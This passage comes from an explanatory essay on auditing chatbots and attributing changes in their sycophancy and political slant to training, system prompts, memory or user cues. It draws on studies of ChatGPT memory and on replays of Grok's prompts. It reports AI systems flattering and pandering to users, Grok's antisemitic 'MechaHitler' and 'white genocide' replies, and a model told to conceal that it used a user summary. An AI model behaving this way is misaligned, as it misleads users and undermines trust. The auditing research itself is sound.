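The other premise, that an outsider sees only outputs, is often too pessimistic. Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to candidate tokens. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found that these identify the model that produced them. The last layers of nearly all current models scale the activations to a fixed length, which places them on a sphere, and then stretch and rotate it into a many-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the final weights.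 In tests with four open models, each model's outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other. The method even distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from a version saved slightly earlier in its training.

This is consistent with Camargo's proof, since two systems with exactly equal probabilities would also have equal log-probabilities. Real models, however, cannot produce every conceivable Q, and exact log-probabilities reveal differences that samples of text would hide. Adjusting the scores of an unchanged model should normally push its outputs off the ellipse. To check for this, the auditor has to know the ellipse, and Finlayson and colleagues consider it infeasible to extract one from a commercial-scale model through an API. The check would therefore suit an inspector to whom the provider has given the final-layer parameters, but not a journalist. Camargo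 accepts that log-probabilities, open weights or policy documents can greatly reduce the problem.

When two causes predict the same responses, no number of responses can change the odds between them, but background knowledge can still make one more likely. Suppose a tester considers retraining and a new prompt equally likely, then finds a release note announcing an updated model on the day the responses changed. If providers publish such a note for nine retrainings in ten, and one coincides with only one prompt change in twenty, the likelihood ratio is 18 and the probability of retraining rises to 95 per cent. Similarly, a secret adjustment that favours one party should be given a low prior probability unless there is evidence for it.

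An auditor can also intervene. If the auditor adds "I have quit my job for this" to a randomly chosen half of the messages, the difference in responses between the two halves measures the effect of those words, regardless of how the system works internally. Switching memory off is another intervention of this kind.

Changing the message is less informative about components that cannot be switched on and off. Camargo's proof works in every context, so in principle an adjustment could copy a retrained model on any message. But the adjustment would have to differ for each message, and simpler adjustments make predictions that can fail. The adjustment in the example raised the odds of praise from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of 6. If the company applies that factor to all business plans, then strong plans that the old system praised 70 per cent of the time should now receive praise 93 per cent of the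 time, and hopeless plans should go from 5 per cent to 24 per cent. A tester who had kept the old rates could check these predictions. If hopeless plans still got praise only 5 per cent of the time, the fixed factor would be wrong. If both predictions held, the fixed factor would gain support, because retraining could have led to almost any pair of figures.

When two explanations predict the same replies in every test an auditor can run, the replies give no reason to prefer either, and any preference has to come from records, timing, plausibility or deeper access. This claim is narrower than Camargo's numbered steps might suggest. Tests often cannot distinguish between explanations that involve the weights, hidden text from the provider or adjustments to scores, but they usually can when an explanation involves the user's own words. A published archive of old system prompts can also make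 the hidden-text explanation distinguishable, because a tester can replay the prompt from before the shift.

### When both causes were necessary

Several of these possible causes may have worked together, although the discussion so far treats them as rivals. The geneticist Richard Lewontin warned against confusing the two situations in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). Doctors may need to tell alternative causes apart, for instance whether a disorder comes from one rare gene or from many small genetic effects acting together with the environment. Analysing causes that combine to produce one result is a different problem. If two men lay bricks, Lewontin writes, counting the bricks each man laid fairly measures their contributions. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he considers it absurd to compare the volume of mortar with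 the volume of bricks.

Suppose a company retrained its model and, in the same week, added "match the user's tone" to the system prompt. Someone with access to the old versions of both then measured how often each combination of model and prompt flattered users. The rates in this example are invented.

| | Plain prompt | "Match the user's tone" |
|---|---|---|
| Old training | 10% | 20% |
| New training | 30% | 70% |

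Biologists call this kind of table, which pairs each combination of causes with its result, a norm of reaction. Lewontin considered it the real object of study because it shows what would happen if someone changed any of the causes.

The usual way to analyse such a table is to apply the but-for test, which lawyers use to decide whether an act caused a harm by considering whether the harm would have happened without it. Without the new prompt, the rate would be 30 per cent instead of 70, so the prompt made a difference of 40 points. Without the new training, it would be 20 per cent, so the training made a difference of 50. These differences add up to 90 points, but the rate rose by only 60, from 10 per cent to 70.

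The prompt alone adds 10 points and the training alone adds 20, but together they add 60. The extra 30 points are the interaction, which appears only when both causes are present. Removing either cause removes all 30, so both but-for figures include them. Perhaps the new training made the model much more responsive to instructions about tone, and people who submit business plans tend to sound excited. Each figure correctly predicts the result of undoing one change, but adding the two figures overstates the total effect because it counts the interaction twice. OpenAI suspected a combination of this sort in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, saying that changes that had each looked beneficial may together have tipped the model into sycophancy.

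The size of an interaction depends partly on the scale used to measure it. If each change had multiplied the odds of flattery by a constant factor, as the adjustment in the earlier example did, the two together would have produced a rate of 49 per cent. By that standard the surplus is 21 points instead of 30, so in this example the two changes reinforce each other on either scale.

The but-for test can also miss causes. Suppose the prompt alone would raise the rate of flattery to 70 per cent, a stored note about the user's lost job would do the same, and having both would add nothing more. Removing either one leaves the rate at 70 per cent, so someone who removed one at a time, putting it back before removing the other, would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The rate falls only when both are removed.

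The rates of flattery across many conversations do not establish whether a particular reply would have been flattering without the new prompt or the new training. Suppose that 70 of 100 conversations contain flattery with both, and that 30 would have contained it without the new prompt. At least 40 of the 70 then depended on the prompt, because at most 30 would have been flattering anyway. All 70 may have depended on it, if the 30 flattering replies would have occurred in other conversations. The chance that a particular flattering reply depended on the prompt is therefore between 57 and 100 per cent. If 20 conversations would have contained flattery without the new training, the same reasoning gives at least 71 per cent for the training, so some replies must have depended on both. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) describes a similar consensus in biology, that it makes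 no sense to give either genes or environment particular credit for one organism's trait, even though one of them may account for more of the differences across a population.

### Dividing a rise into shares

One way to estimate what percentage of the change was due to training is to introduce the changes in order and credit each with what it adds, but the result depends on the order. If the prompt comes first, it adds 10 points and the training adds 50. If the training comes first, it adds 20 and the prompt adds 40. The prompt's share of the 60-point rise is therefore 17 per cent in the first case and 67 per cent in the second. If the company changed the prompt on Monday and the model on Thursday, it may make sense to count the prompt first. That order describes how the rise unfolded, but the prompt would have looked far more important if the company had reversed the days.

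The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them:

prompt: (10 + 40)/2 = 25 points
training: (50 + 20)/2 = 35 points.

This is the same as giving each cause what it adds alone and dividing the 30 points of interaction equally. The method is attractive because the shares add up to the whole rise, two causes that behave identically get equal shares, and a component that never changes the rate gets nothing. It is the only method that meets these three requirements and a fourth, about how shares from separate measurements add up.

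It determines how to divide the 60 points under those rules, but it doesn't predict how much a repair would reduce flattery. If a company read "prompt: 25 points" and deleted the instruction, flattery would fall by 40 points. Dividing the interaction equally also doesn't show that the people involved are equally responsible. If the prompt's author knew that the new model overreacted to such instructions and the trainers did not know about the prompt, most people would not blame them equally for the 30 points that required both the prompt and the new model.

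The shares also depend on what counts as one cause. Suppose the new training consisted of new example answers and a new reward, and neither had any effect without the other. Counting them separately makes three causes, which can be added in six orders, and averaging over those orders gives 20 points each to the prompt, the examples and the reward. The prompt's share falls from 25 to 20 and training's total rises from 35 to 40, although the system behaves exactly as before.

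Statisticians often answer a different question, how much of the variation each factor accounts for, and Lewontin mainly objected to treating the result as an analysis of causes. Suppose the company serves all four combinations at once, each to a quarter of its users. Training then accounts for 59 per cent of the variation in flattery rates between these groups, the prompt for 30 per cent and the interaction for 11. If the company then moves 90 per cent of users to the new training and keeps the new prompt on for half of the users of each version, training's share drops to 23 per cent and the prompt's rises to 72. The rates in the table stay the same, and only the number of users in each cell changes. If everyone had the new training, it would account for none of the variation, but undoing it would still cut the rate from 70 per cent to 20 for users with the new prompt. Similarly, Lewontin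 points out that even a trait with a heritability of 1.0, meaning that all of its variation goes with genetic differences, can change completely when the environment does.

Removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. In the equal mix, the variance between groups is 519 squared percentage points. If the company gives every user the new prompt, the variance rises to 625, because the two versions of the model differ most under that prompt.

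Lewontin allowed one exception, for effects that simply add up. If the new training and new prompt together had produced 40 per cent flattery instead of 70, the prompt would add 10 points and the training 20, whichever came first. Removing each change, averaging over orders and reading down the table would all give the same answer, and percentage shares wouldn't mislead. But a tester has to measure all four cells to know that the effects add up, and an outsider who saw only the system before and after the update has just two.

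Even a complete table does not explain its labels. In *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* (2006), Peter Taylor objects that Lewontin's examples do not clearly separate effects from the measurable factors behind them, which hides how hard it is to get from the effects to the factors. "New training" is one such label. The company would know that undoing the update lowers flattery by 50 points under the new prompt, but not which examples or rewards to repair. To find out, it would have to train more versions, leaving out different parts of the update, and measure each one.

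## Measuring the effect of the user's words, history and memory

Outsiders can test the user's contribution to a chatbot's tone or stance better than any other cause, because they control it. They can send the same service two versions of a message that differ only in the cue being tested, on the same day and in random order. They cannot see or freeze the weights and the system prompt, but randomizing the order means that anything the provider changes between the two messages affects both versions equally on average.

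### Why old conversations are a poor substitute

Suppose a researcher studies stored logs instead. The chatbot flattered 50 per cent of users who pushed for agreement, with phrases such as "this is good, right?", and 25 per cent of users who did not. Pushing seems to double the rate. But suppose the chatbot flatters 60 per cent of people who share poems and 10 per cent of people who ask about tax, whether they push or not. If 80 per cent of the pushers and 30 per cent of the others were sharing poems, the overall rates are

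0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × 10 = 50 per cent and 0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 10 = 25 per cent,

although pushing has no effect at all. Topic is a confounder here, because it is related both to whether users push and to how the chatbot responds.

The researcher could solve this by comparing poems with poems. Mood and history are harder to control for. People who push may also be more anxious, or have memories full of earlier praise, and a transcript records little of this. Pushing can also be an effect of the chatbot's tone as well as a cause, because a user who gets a cool first reply may push for a warmer one.

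The West Virginia voter in NPR's report told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigration. He also complained that ChatGPT had earlier refused to discuss politics with him. This time it agreed to help. A reader can't determine from the log whether the complaint, the wording of the request, his stored history or a change in the product made the difference.

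Random assignment removes these links. If a coin flip determines which messages contain "this is good, right?", both groups will have similar proportions of anxious users, poets and people with traits that nobody recorded.

### Adding one cue to a fixed question

The simplest experiments add a sentence about the user to a standard question. In an early one, Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 the user's political affiliation before asking factual questions about public figures and organisations. Left-leaning users tended to get more positive statements about left-leaning subjects.

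*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), an MIT project that questioned a dozen models almost daily during the campaign, included a similar test. According to Polityka's *Wiemy, jak AI reagowała na wybory w USA*, the researchers added statements such as "I am a Democrat", and the models kept to the facts but changed their arguments and choice of information. On US health care, Claude 3.5 Sonnet emphasised access and affordability to Democrats, and market solutions and lower costs to Republicans. The Gemini models responded most to such statements, followed by Claude and GPT.

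Few people start a conversation with a chatbot by naming their party, though. *AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint, describes a more natural test, in which language models played users with different political views and talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating an ideology. It found consistent evidence that the chatbots pandered to these users' apparent views. But a simulated user reacts to each reply, so two conversations differ in many ways after a few turns. This kind of experiment measures the effect of a whole persona and cannot isolate the effect of any one cue.

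Invented users also lack a real history with the product. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) used three personas, two political and one neutral, to study custom instructions and memory in ChatGPT. Researchers at Princeton studied real people's accounts instead.

### Switching memory on and off in real accounts

The first Princeton audit ran from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the US midterms. According to the CITP Blog, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first reported their party, ideology and voting intention, then installed a browser extension that sent questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. The researchers never shared the reported information with ChatGPT. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the current administration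 or local news, such as a Trump rally in Port Huron. Others asked for voting advice, such as whom to choose in the Texas Senate race if the user cares most about the cost of living.

The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the four answers together, in random order and without labels showing which had used memory.

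Each question's four answers make two pairs from the same setting and four pairs that mix the settings. If memory had no effect, the mixed pairs would differ no more, on average, than the same-setting pairs. They differed by 0.12 standard deviations (SD) more, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The SD measures how widely scores spread. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if memory had no effect, was below 0.001. Memory therefore had a real but small effect, adding about 20 per cent to ChatGPT's usual variation between answers.

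Memory had the largest effect on answers about local news, at 0.24 SD. On that topic, answers with and without memory differed by at least a point in 38 per cent of comparisons, compared with 24 per cent for pairs of answers from the same setting.

The researchers also checked whether memory moved answers towards the user's own party, since a difference could go in any direction. It did, by 0.10 SD (p < 0.05). An answer with memory was at least a point closer to the user's party 19 per cent of the time and at least a point further away 14 per cent of the time, so a single pair of screenshots would be weak evidence of a shift towards the user's party. Answers to Democrats moved 0.11 SD towards the Democratic side, and answers to Republicans moved 0.08 SD towards the Republican side, though the Republican shift alone could be due to chance.

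The two parties' answers also moved most on different types of question, Democrats' on voting advice (0.24 SD) and Republicans' on local news (0.31 SD). Both results have p-values below 0.05, but they deserve some caution because two parties and four types of question make eight combinations. Even if no effects existed, eight independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time.

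The slant was hard to see in any one answer. Memory did not change the tone ChatGPT used about the candidates or the political lean of the sites it cited, so the researchers think the answers differed in what they emphasised. The order in which answers named the candidates is evidence that does not depend on the AI judges. Switching memory on reduced the share of answers to Democrats that named the Republican candidate first from 56 to 48 per cent (p < 0.01). For Republicans, the share fell from 59 to 56 per cent, which could be chance and, if real, would be unfavourable to their party.

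Because only the memory setting changed within each user, memory caused the extra difference between answers, but the comparison doesn't show which stored detail mattered. Turning memory off also doesn't remove all information about the user, since a model can often still access their full name, rough location and usage data. And because participants weren't randomly assigned to a party, Democrats and Republicans may also differ in age, occupation and the subjects they discuss with ChatGPT, so party may not be the reason for a difference in the memory effect between them.

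### A change that the second audit could not explain

From 11 to 14 November, the researchers repeated the audit with 167 users from the same states. The table combines the results from both CITP Blog posts.

| Result | 31 October–3 November | 11–14 November |
|---|---|---|
| Extra difference in slant with memory | 0.12 SD (p < 0.001) | 0.16 SD (p < 0.001) |
| Movement towards the user's party with memory | 0.10 SD (p < 0.05) | 0.08 SD (p = 0.07) |
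| Voting-advice answers that named a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
| Of these, with memory on / off | 2 / 0 | 17 / 17 |
| Voting-advice questions answered with a citation to Democracy Works | 78% | 0% |
| Distance from neutral, voting advice | 0.60 points | 0.76 points |
| Distance from neutral, all answers | 0.71 points | 0.66 points |
| Average length, voting advice | 506 words | 377 words |

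The memory effect replicated at a similar size. The movement towards the user's party was no longer statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the estimates of 0.10 and 0.08 are so close that this is little evidence that the effect weakened.

The share of voting-advice answers that named a candidate rose from 0.3 to 5.5 per cent, which is much too large an increase to be due to chance. Most of these answers favoured Democrats. In one about corporate corruption in Texas, ChatGPT first called the Democrat James Talarico the closest match to the user's priorities, then gave a table of only his positions. The audit therefore detected a change in behaviour but could not identify its cause, because several things had changed at once.

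By then the election was over, and the researchers had changed the question from whom the user should vote for to whom they should have voted for, since the original no longer made sense. The researchers say they cannot tell which change ChatGPT was responding to. Either explanation would fit a rule against naming candidates that applies only to upcoming votes.

ChatGPT had also stopped citing Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with election officials. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists it as OpenAI's partner for procedural questions, such as where to vote. OpenAI may have ended this arrangement, along with other election safeguards, once the polls closed. Before the vote, the answers that relied on Democracy Works were the ones that declined to pick a candidate, but the researchers could not show that losing the source led ChatGPT to start picking.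 A single decision at OpenAI could have caused both changes.

The product may also have changed. GPT-6.2 can be ruled out as a cause, since Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it on 17 November and began adding it to ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 23 November, after the second audit had ended. However, OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* lists a new ChatGPT feature for businesses on 10 November, the day before the audit began. The feature probably has nothing to do with voting advice, but OpenAI was clearly changing the product that week, and it does not announce every change.

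ChatGPT named candidates equally often with memory on and off, so users' stored histories probably did not cause the rise, although counts this small are also consistent with a true difference of three or four percentage points. When the researchers repeated news questions, the average slant of the answers stayed almost the same, at −0.93 and −0.92 points, which is also evidence against a general shift to the left or right.

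A few extra questions could have helped separate the effect of the date from the effect of the wording. In October, someone could have asked whom they should have voted for in the 2024 Senate race in Texas. In mid-November, they could have asked whom to support in a governor's race due in 2027. If ChatGPT restricts advice on any upcoming vote, it should name candidates more readily in the first case. If it had restrictions only for the 2026 campaign season, it should name them more readily in the second. Even then, the end of those restrictions would be hard to distinguish from an unannounced update in the same week.

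### Extracted memories and full conversations

ChatGPT's memory setting turns all its stored memories of a user on or off together. Through an API, researchers can supply a history piece by piece and find out which parts affect the chatbot's tone and stance.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, for an average of 90 queries each. They then prepended each student's conversations to ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it suggested no fault on the poster's part. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores matched the majority view of human raters 81.5 per cent of the time.

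In another condition, the models received a memory profile, a short description of the student that a model wrote from the same conversations. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points from the rate without context.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
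| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Most of Gemini's 12-point rise may come from having a long conversation of any kind in its input, rather than from what it had learned about the students. Jain and colleagues tested this by stringing together unrelated artificial chats until they were as long as each student's history. These contained nothing about the user, yet they raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini, 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 15 in Llama. The Llama figures are less reliable because that model produced gibberish with 55 per cent of the artificial histories and 38 per cent of the real ones. The researchers excluded those cases, so the remaining ones may not be comparable.

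The large effect of memory profiles could come from the information about the user or from the instruction to personalise the answer, which accompanied the profiles but not the full conversations. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction may matter more.

The researchers also had students rate how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Adding a student's history made no clear difference on average. The match improved when the model could guess the student's politics, by 0.20 points on a four-point scale for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini with each step in the guess's accuracy. But the researchers could not assign accuracy at random. Students whose politics are easy to guess may discuss politics more or hold more typical views, so, as in a study of logs, these differences could explain the result. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with topics,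 because they could not identify each topic's separate effect from 38 people.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, separated the content of a memory from the instruction that comes with it. They generated short conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked the models a question that the misconception could lead them to answer wrongly. They counted how often a model switched to the wrong answer suggested by the misconception, among questions it had answered correctly without context.

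On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 changed its answer 5.7 per cent of the time when it could read the whole conversation, and 41.2 per cent of the time when it received only the notes that Mem0, a commercial memory system, had extracted from that conversation. With notes from two other systems, MemOS and Zep, the rates were 34.3 and 18.1 per cent. The effect was much smaller on questions about science and medicine, where the rate was 1.1 per cent with the whole conversation and between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent with extracted notes. Asking those questions again without any context produced a rate of 1.3 per cent, so the full conversation made no difference beyond chance.

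Bensal and colleagues then combined each kind of content with different prompts. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer on the moral dilemmas.

| | Minimal prompt | Prompt written for memories |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Under the minimal prompt, replacing the conversation with extracted memories added 15 points. This was a larger effect than replacing the minimal prompt with the memory prompt, which added 9 points when the full conversation was kept. Making both changes added 19 points rather than 24, so their effects partly overlap.

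Extraction probably does this damage by keeping what the user said and dropping what the assistant replied. When the simulated assistant criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, the rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7 to 42.1 per cent. When the user then took the claim back, the rate fell to 6.9 per cent. Brevity does not seem to be the problem, because a summary about as short as the notes, but covering both sides of the conversation, reduced the rate from 41.0 to 12.8 per cent. Models seem to give too much weight to whatever the notes contain, and not only to please the user. When the stored belief was correct, it led them to fix between 72 and 87 per cent of their initial mistakes on the moral dilemmas.

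The conversations were artificial, and Bensal and colleagues did not test ChatGPT's own memory. Still, their result suggests that if the app worked from notes, trying to reproduce a flattering reply by pasting the user's old chats into an API request could make the system look much less sycophantic than it was for that user. Using the stored notes would be more faithful, and users can donate them to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) uses donated data to study ChatGPT's memory. The reply alone may not show that the model used notes. In the memory condition of *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalisation, researchers instructed the model to use a summary of past conversations but not to say that it had one.

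Some published rates of memory-driven sycophancy are far higher. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 combinations of stored beliefs and questions that called for a neutral answer, and found a median failure rate of 97.8 per cent. The researchers used a search program to find combinations that made models fail, and counted a combination as a failure if any of three replies was sycophantic. If replies were independent and every combination equally difficult, a model that failed in 72 per cent of individual replies would reach 97.8 per cent under this rule. Pulipaka and colleagues consider these scenarios close to real use, but because the combinations were selected for failures, the failure rate does not measure how often ordinary users get such replies.

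Their control conditions are more useful for finding causes. Switching the memories off reduced sycophancy substantially. In a companion test, which measured how often irrelevant memories crept into answers, they replaced each question's memories with another question's, and failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Swapping is often a better control than removal because the model still receives a set of memories, so a change in the answers is more likely to come from the content of the memories.

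The same approach works for one stored note, such as the one about the coffee-cart owner's lost job. *ConMem* (2026) describes an audit that compares a control reply with a treatment reply for a single candidate memory. An AI auditor decides whether the memory materially changed the reply and whether the change was useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. Unlike the judges at Princeton, the auditor knows which reply is which, and one pair of replies is not enough to separate the note's effect from chance. A stronger test would collect many replies with the note and many without it, then have a judge score them blind. It could still miss the note's influence if another note repeated the same information.

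### Testing a message word by word

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes changing one word at a time to search for the part of a message that acted as a cue. The method requires only black-box access to the model and a tool that turns text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

The program replaces a word with one that has a similar embedding, then collects one batch of replies to the original message and another to the altered one. It converts the replies into embeddings as well and measures how far apart they are. In terms of average distances *D* between pairs of replies, the score for a word is

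E = 2 × D(original, altered) − D(original, original) − D(altered, altered).

Suppose the program changes "quit" to "left" in "I have quit my job for this". If the average distance is 0.30 between the two batches of replies, 0.20 within the original batch and 0.22 within the altered one, the score is 2 × 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.22 = 0.18. If the word made no difference, the three averages would be about equal and the score close to zero. The null test is the variation among replies to the original message.

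A high score means that the replies changed, but not that they became warmer or more partisan, so someone still has to score them for tone or stance. The result also depends on the substitute word. Replacing "quit" with "left" barely changes the meaning, but a program might replace "Democrat" with "Republican", which reverses the cue. Because the method changes single words, it can miss a cue that several phrases convey together.

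Testing every word in a 200-word message, with five substitutes per word and 20 replies to each altered version, takes 20,000 replies. Even if no word had an effect, about ten of the 200 would appear to have one at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The method is therefore best for finding phrases that might matter, which a tester can then check by adding each one to a random half of a new set of messages.

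Rauba and colleagues also compared seven models on one medical prompt and found that the models differed in which words most affected their replies. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and no higher than 0.44 for any pair. Some of the difference may be noise, since such correlations fluctuated when the researchers collected few replies. Still, a word that strongly affects one model's replies may have little effect on another's.

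### How far a measured effect carries

The effects of larger cues don't carry over reliably either. The memory profiles that raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy by 45 points had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. Even with a single model, the effect of extracted memories depended on the surrounding prompt. The Princeton figures, like any measurement of a chatbot's stance, may not hold for another month or product. If the provider has since replaced the system that gave a puzzling reply, an outsider may no longer be able to measure the effect in that system.

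Measuring a cue's effect also does not explain why the system responds to the cue. Training may have taught it to. Jain and colleagues note that earlier research often attributes sycophancy to training on human preferences. If such training is why a stored note softened the reply about the coffee cart, deleting the note would bring back the criticism for one user, while different training might bring it back for everyone with a similar note. An outsider can delete the note and measure the difference, but measuring the effect of training requires differently trained versions of the model, and tracing how the note altered the reply requires access to the model's activations.

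## Measuring the effect of the system prompt

Outsiders cannot edit the system prompt that a provider places before a user's message to a chatbot, but researchers can write their own system prompt through an API. If they know which instructions the provider used last month, they can run a replay test, in which they give one model last month's instructions and then this month's, ask the same questions each time, and compare the answers. This test can correct a mistake that *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) warns about, in which users who cannot see the system prompt attribute its effects to the model.

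In a careful replay, the investigator keeps the model, temperature and search settings constant, asks each question many times under each prompt, and uses a blind judge and a null test. Suppose an app praised weak business plans 25 per cent of the time in March and 65 per cent in April. In a replay, April's model praises them 65 per cent of the time with April's prompt and 35 per cent with March's. Restoring the old prompt would therefore remove 30 of the 40 percentage points, and the other 10 need another explanation, such as new weights. The 30-point effect applies only to April's model, since March's might have reacted less to the same instructions.

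### Grok's published prompts

Grok has been a good subject for replay because its developer, xAI, publishes many of its prompts. Grok answers people in a private app and also replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it in a post. xAI started publishing the prompts after May 2025, when Grok's public replies repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt and then made the prompt public.

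xAI never released the altered version, so nobody outside the company could replay it. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes what Grok gave as its instructions, which included accepting the "white genocide" story as real. But a chatbot can invent such a text, and a prompt that someone has extracted from one is evidence of uncertain authenticity. Grok seemed normal again the next day. A quick recovery fits an edited prompt better than retraining, but it doesn't reveal what the edit was.

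In September 2025 the New York Times used the published prompts to study Grok's politics. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API under the prompts xAI had used on different dates. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok replied that it could not say "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, which encouraged "politically incorrect" answers, it replied that the data associated the left with more violent incidents.

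The Times, as quoted by FlowingData, reported that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that an update in early July moved the answers sharply left, and that xAI reversed this within days. Grok's answer on the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" under the 8 July prompt to two under the 11 July prompt, when it called the earlier idea "subjective fluff".

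The counts alone are weak evidence of an overall move to the right. If 21 answers had moved right and 14 left, 35 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 31 per cent of the time. The division by subject is more convincing, because chance would be unlikely to separate economic questions from social ones. According to WBUR (2025), the Times also examined thousands of answers, which suggests that it repeated each question often enough to average out much of the variation between runs.

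The Times took the leftward answers as a sign that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has limited control over Grok through its prompts. That is plausible, but the prompts may have had less to do with abortion than with the media and the government.

The Times also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, and The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant comes from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison supports the claim that the instructions produced most of the slant, but no such comparison can show that anyone intended it. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as Musk's posts. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates. The business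 version may also have received hidden text, since Convovo's API requests to a later Grok contained some that the researchers had not written.

### What a replay takes for granted

A replay recreates the replies people received only if the archived prompt was the one in use at the time and the model in the API behaves like the bot on X.

An archive shows what the provider published, which may not be everything its servers sent to the model. The dates can also be uncertain. NPR dates Grok's July instructions to an update on Sunday the 6th, while an expert quoted in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates the change to Monday the 7th. A one-day discrepancy matters mainly when a bot's behaviour changes within the same week.

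The model behind the bot changed that week too. NPR reported that xAI planned to release a new version on 9 July, and Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 around then. People on X may therefore have encountered a new model and new instructions within days of each other. The replay varied only the instructions, to isolate their effect, so the shift the Times measured may differ from the shift on X. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so nobody can now repeat the test on the original model.

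An API and an app can give different answers even when they use the same model. In Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a reporter asked an older version of Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the API, Claude replied that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides". In the claude.ai app, it firmly rejected the idea. Proof News attributes such gaps to safeguards that companies add to their own chatbots. Anthropic and Meta had told it that their chatbots' election safeguards did not extend to their APIs. A few replies are weak evidence, and Proof News did not run a null test, but the two answers differ so much that chance is an unlikely explanation.

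*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) gives a more troubling example, in which the web version changed but the API did not. The study scored how far Grok 4 validated ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the web version's scores ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75, with a mean of 71.0. The API's mean was 24.8 both times, so a researcher testing only the API would have missed the 38-point rise. The study attributes the rise to an unannounced configuration change and notes that in November Musk reshared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts. New instructions are a good guess, but a change in how the web version searched, or in which model it used, could also explain why the API's scores stayed the same.

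The questions people ask Grok on X also differ from survey questions sent through an API. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the bot on X, found that 54.4 per cent of prompts asked it to check facts or supply context, and that more than half were not in English. PolitiFact reports that the replies are often under 450 characters. Survey questions sent through an API are a reasonable way to look for a political lean, but someone who tags Grok under a post in Portuguese may see more or less of that lean than the survey finds.

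### The antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025

If xAI's account is right, both assumptions failed on 8 July 2025, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X, made insinuations about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler".

Observers soon suspected the system prompt. The version published that weekend told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were "well substantiated", and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. NPR wrote that the behaviour appeared to stem from this update. The inference was reasonable because the line about politically incorrect claims was new, its subject matched the behaviour, and xAI removed it on the Tuesday. However, it was also the only possible cause that outsiders could see.

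Four days later xAI blamed a code update instead, according to the company statement reproduced in *groks instructies*. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code "upstream" of the bot, and the update unexpectedly appended deprecated (retired) instructions to what the model received. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off at about 3.13 p.m. the next day. Most of them look harmless, such as one to reply in the language of the post.

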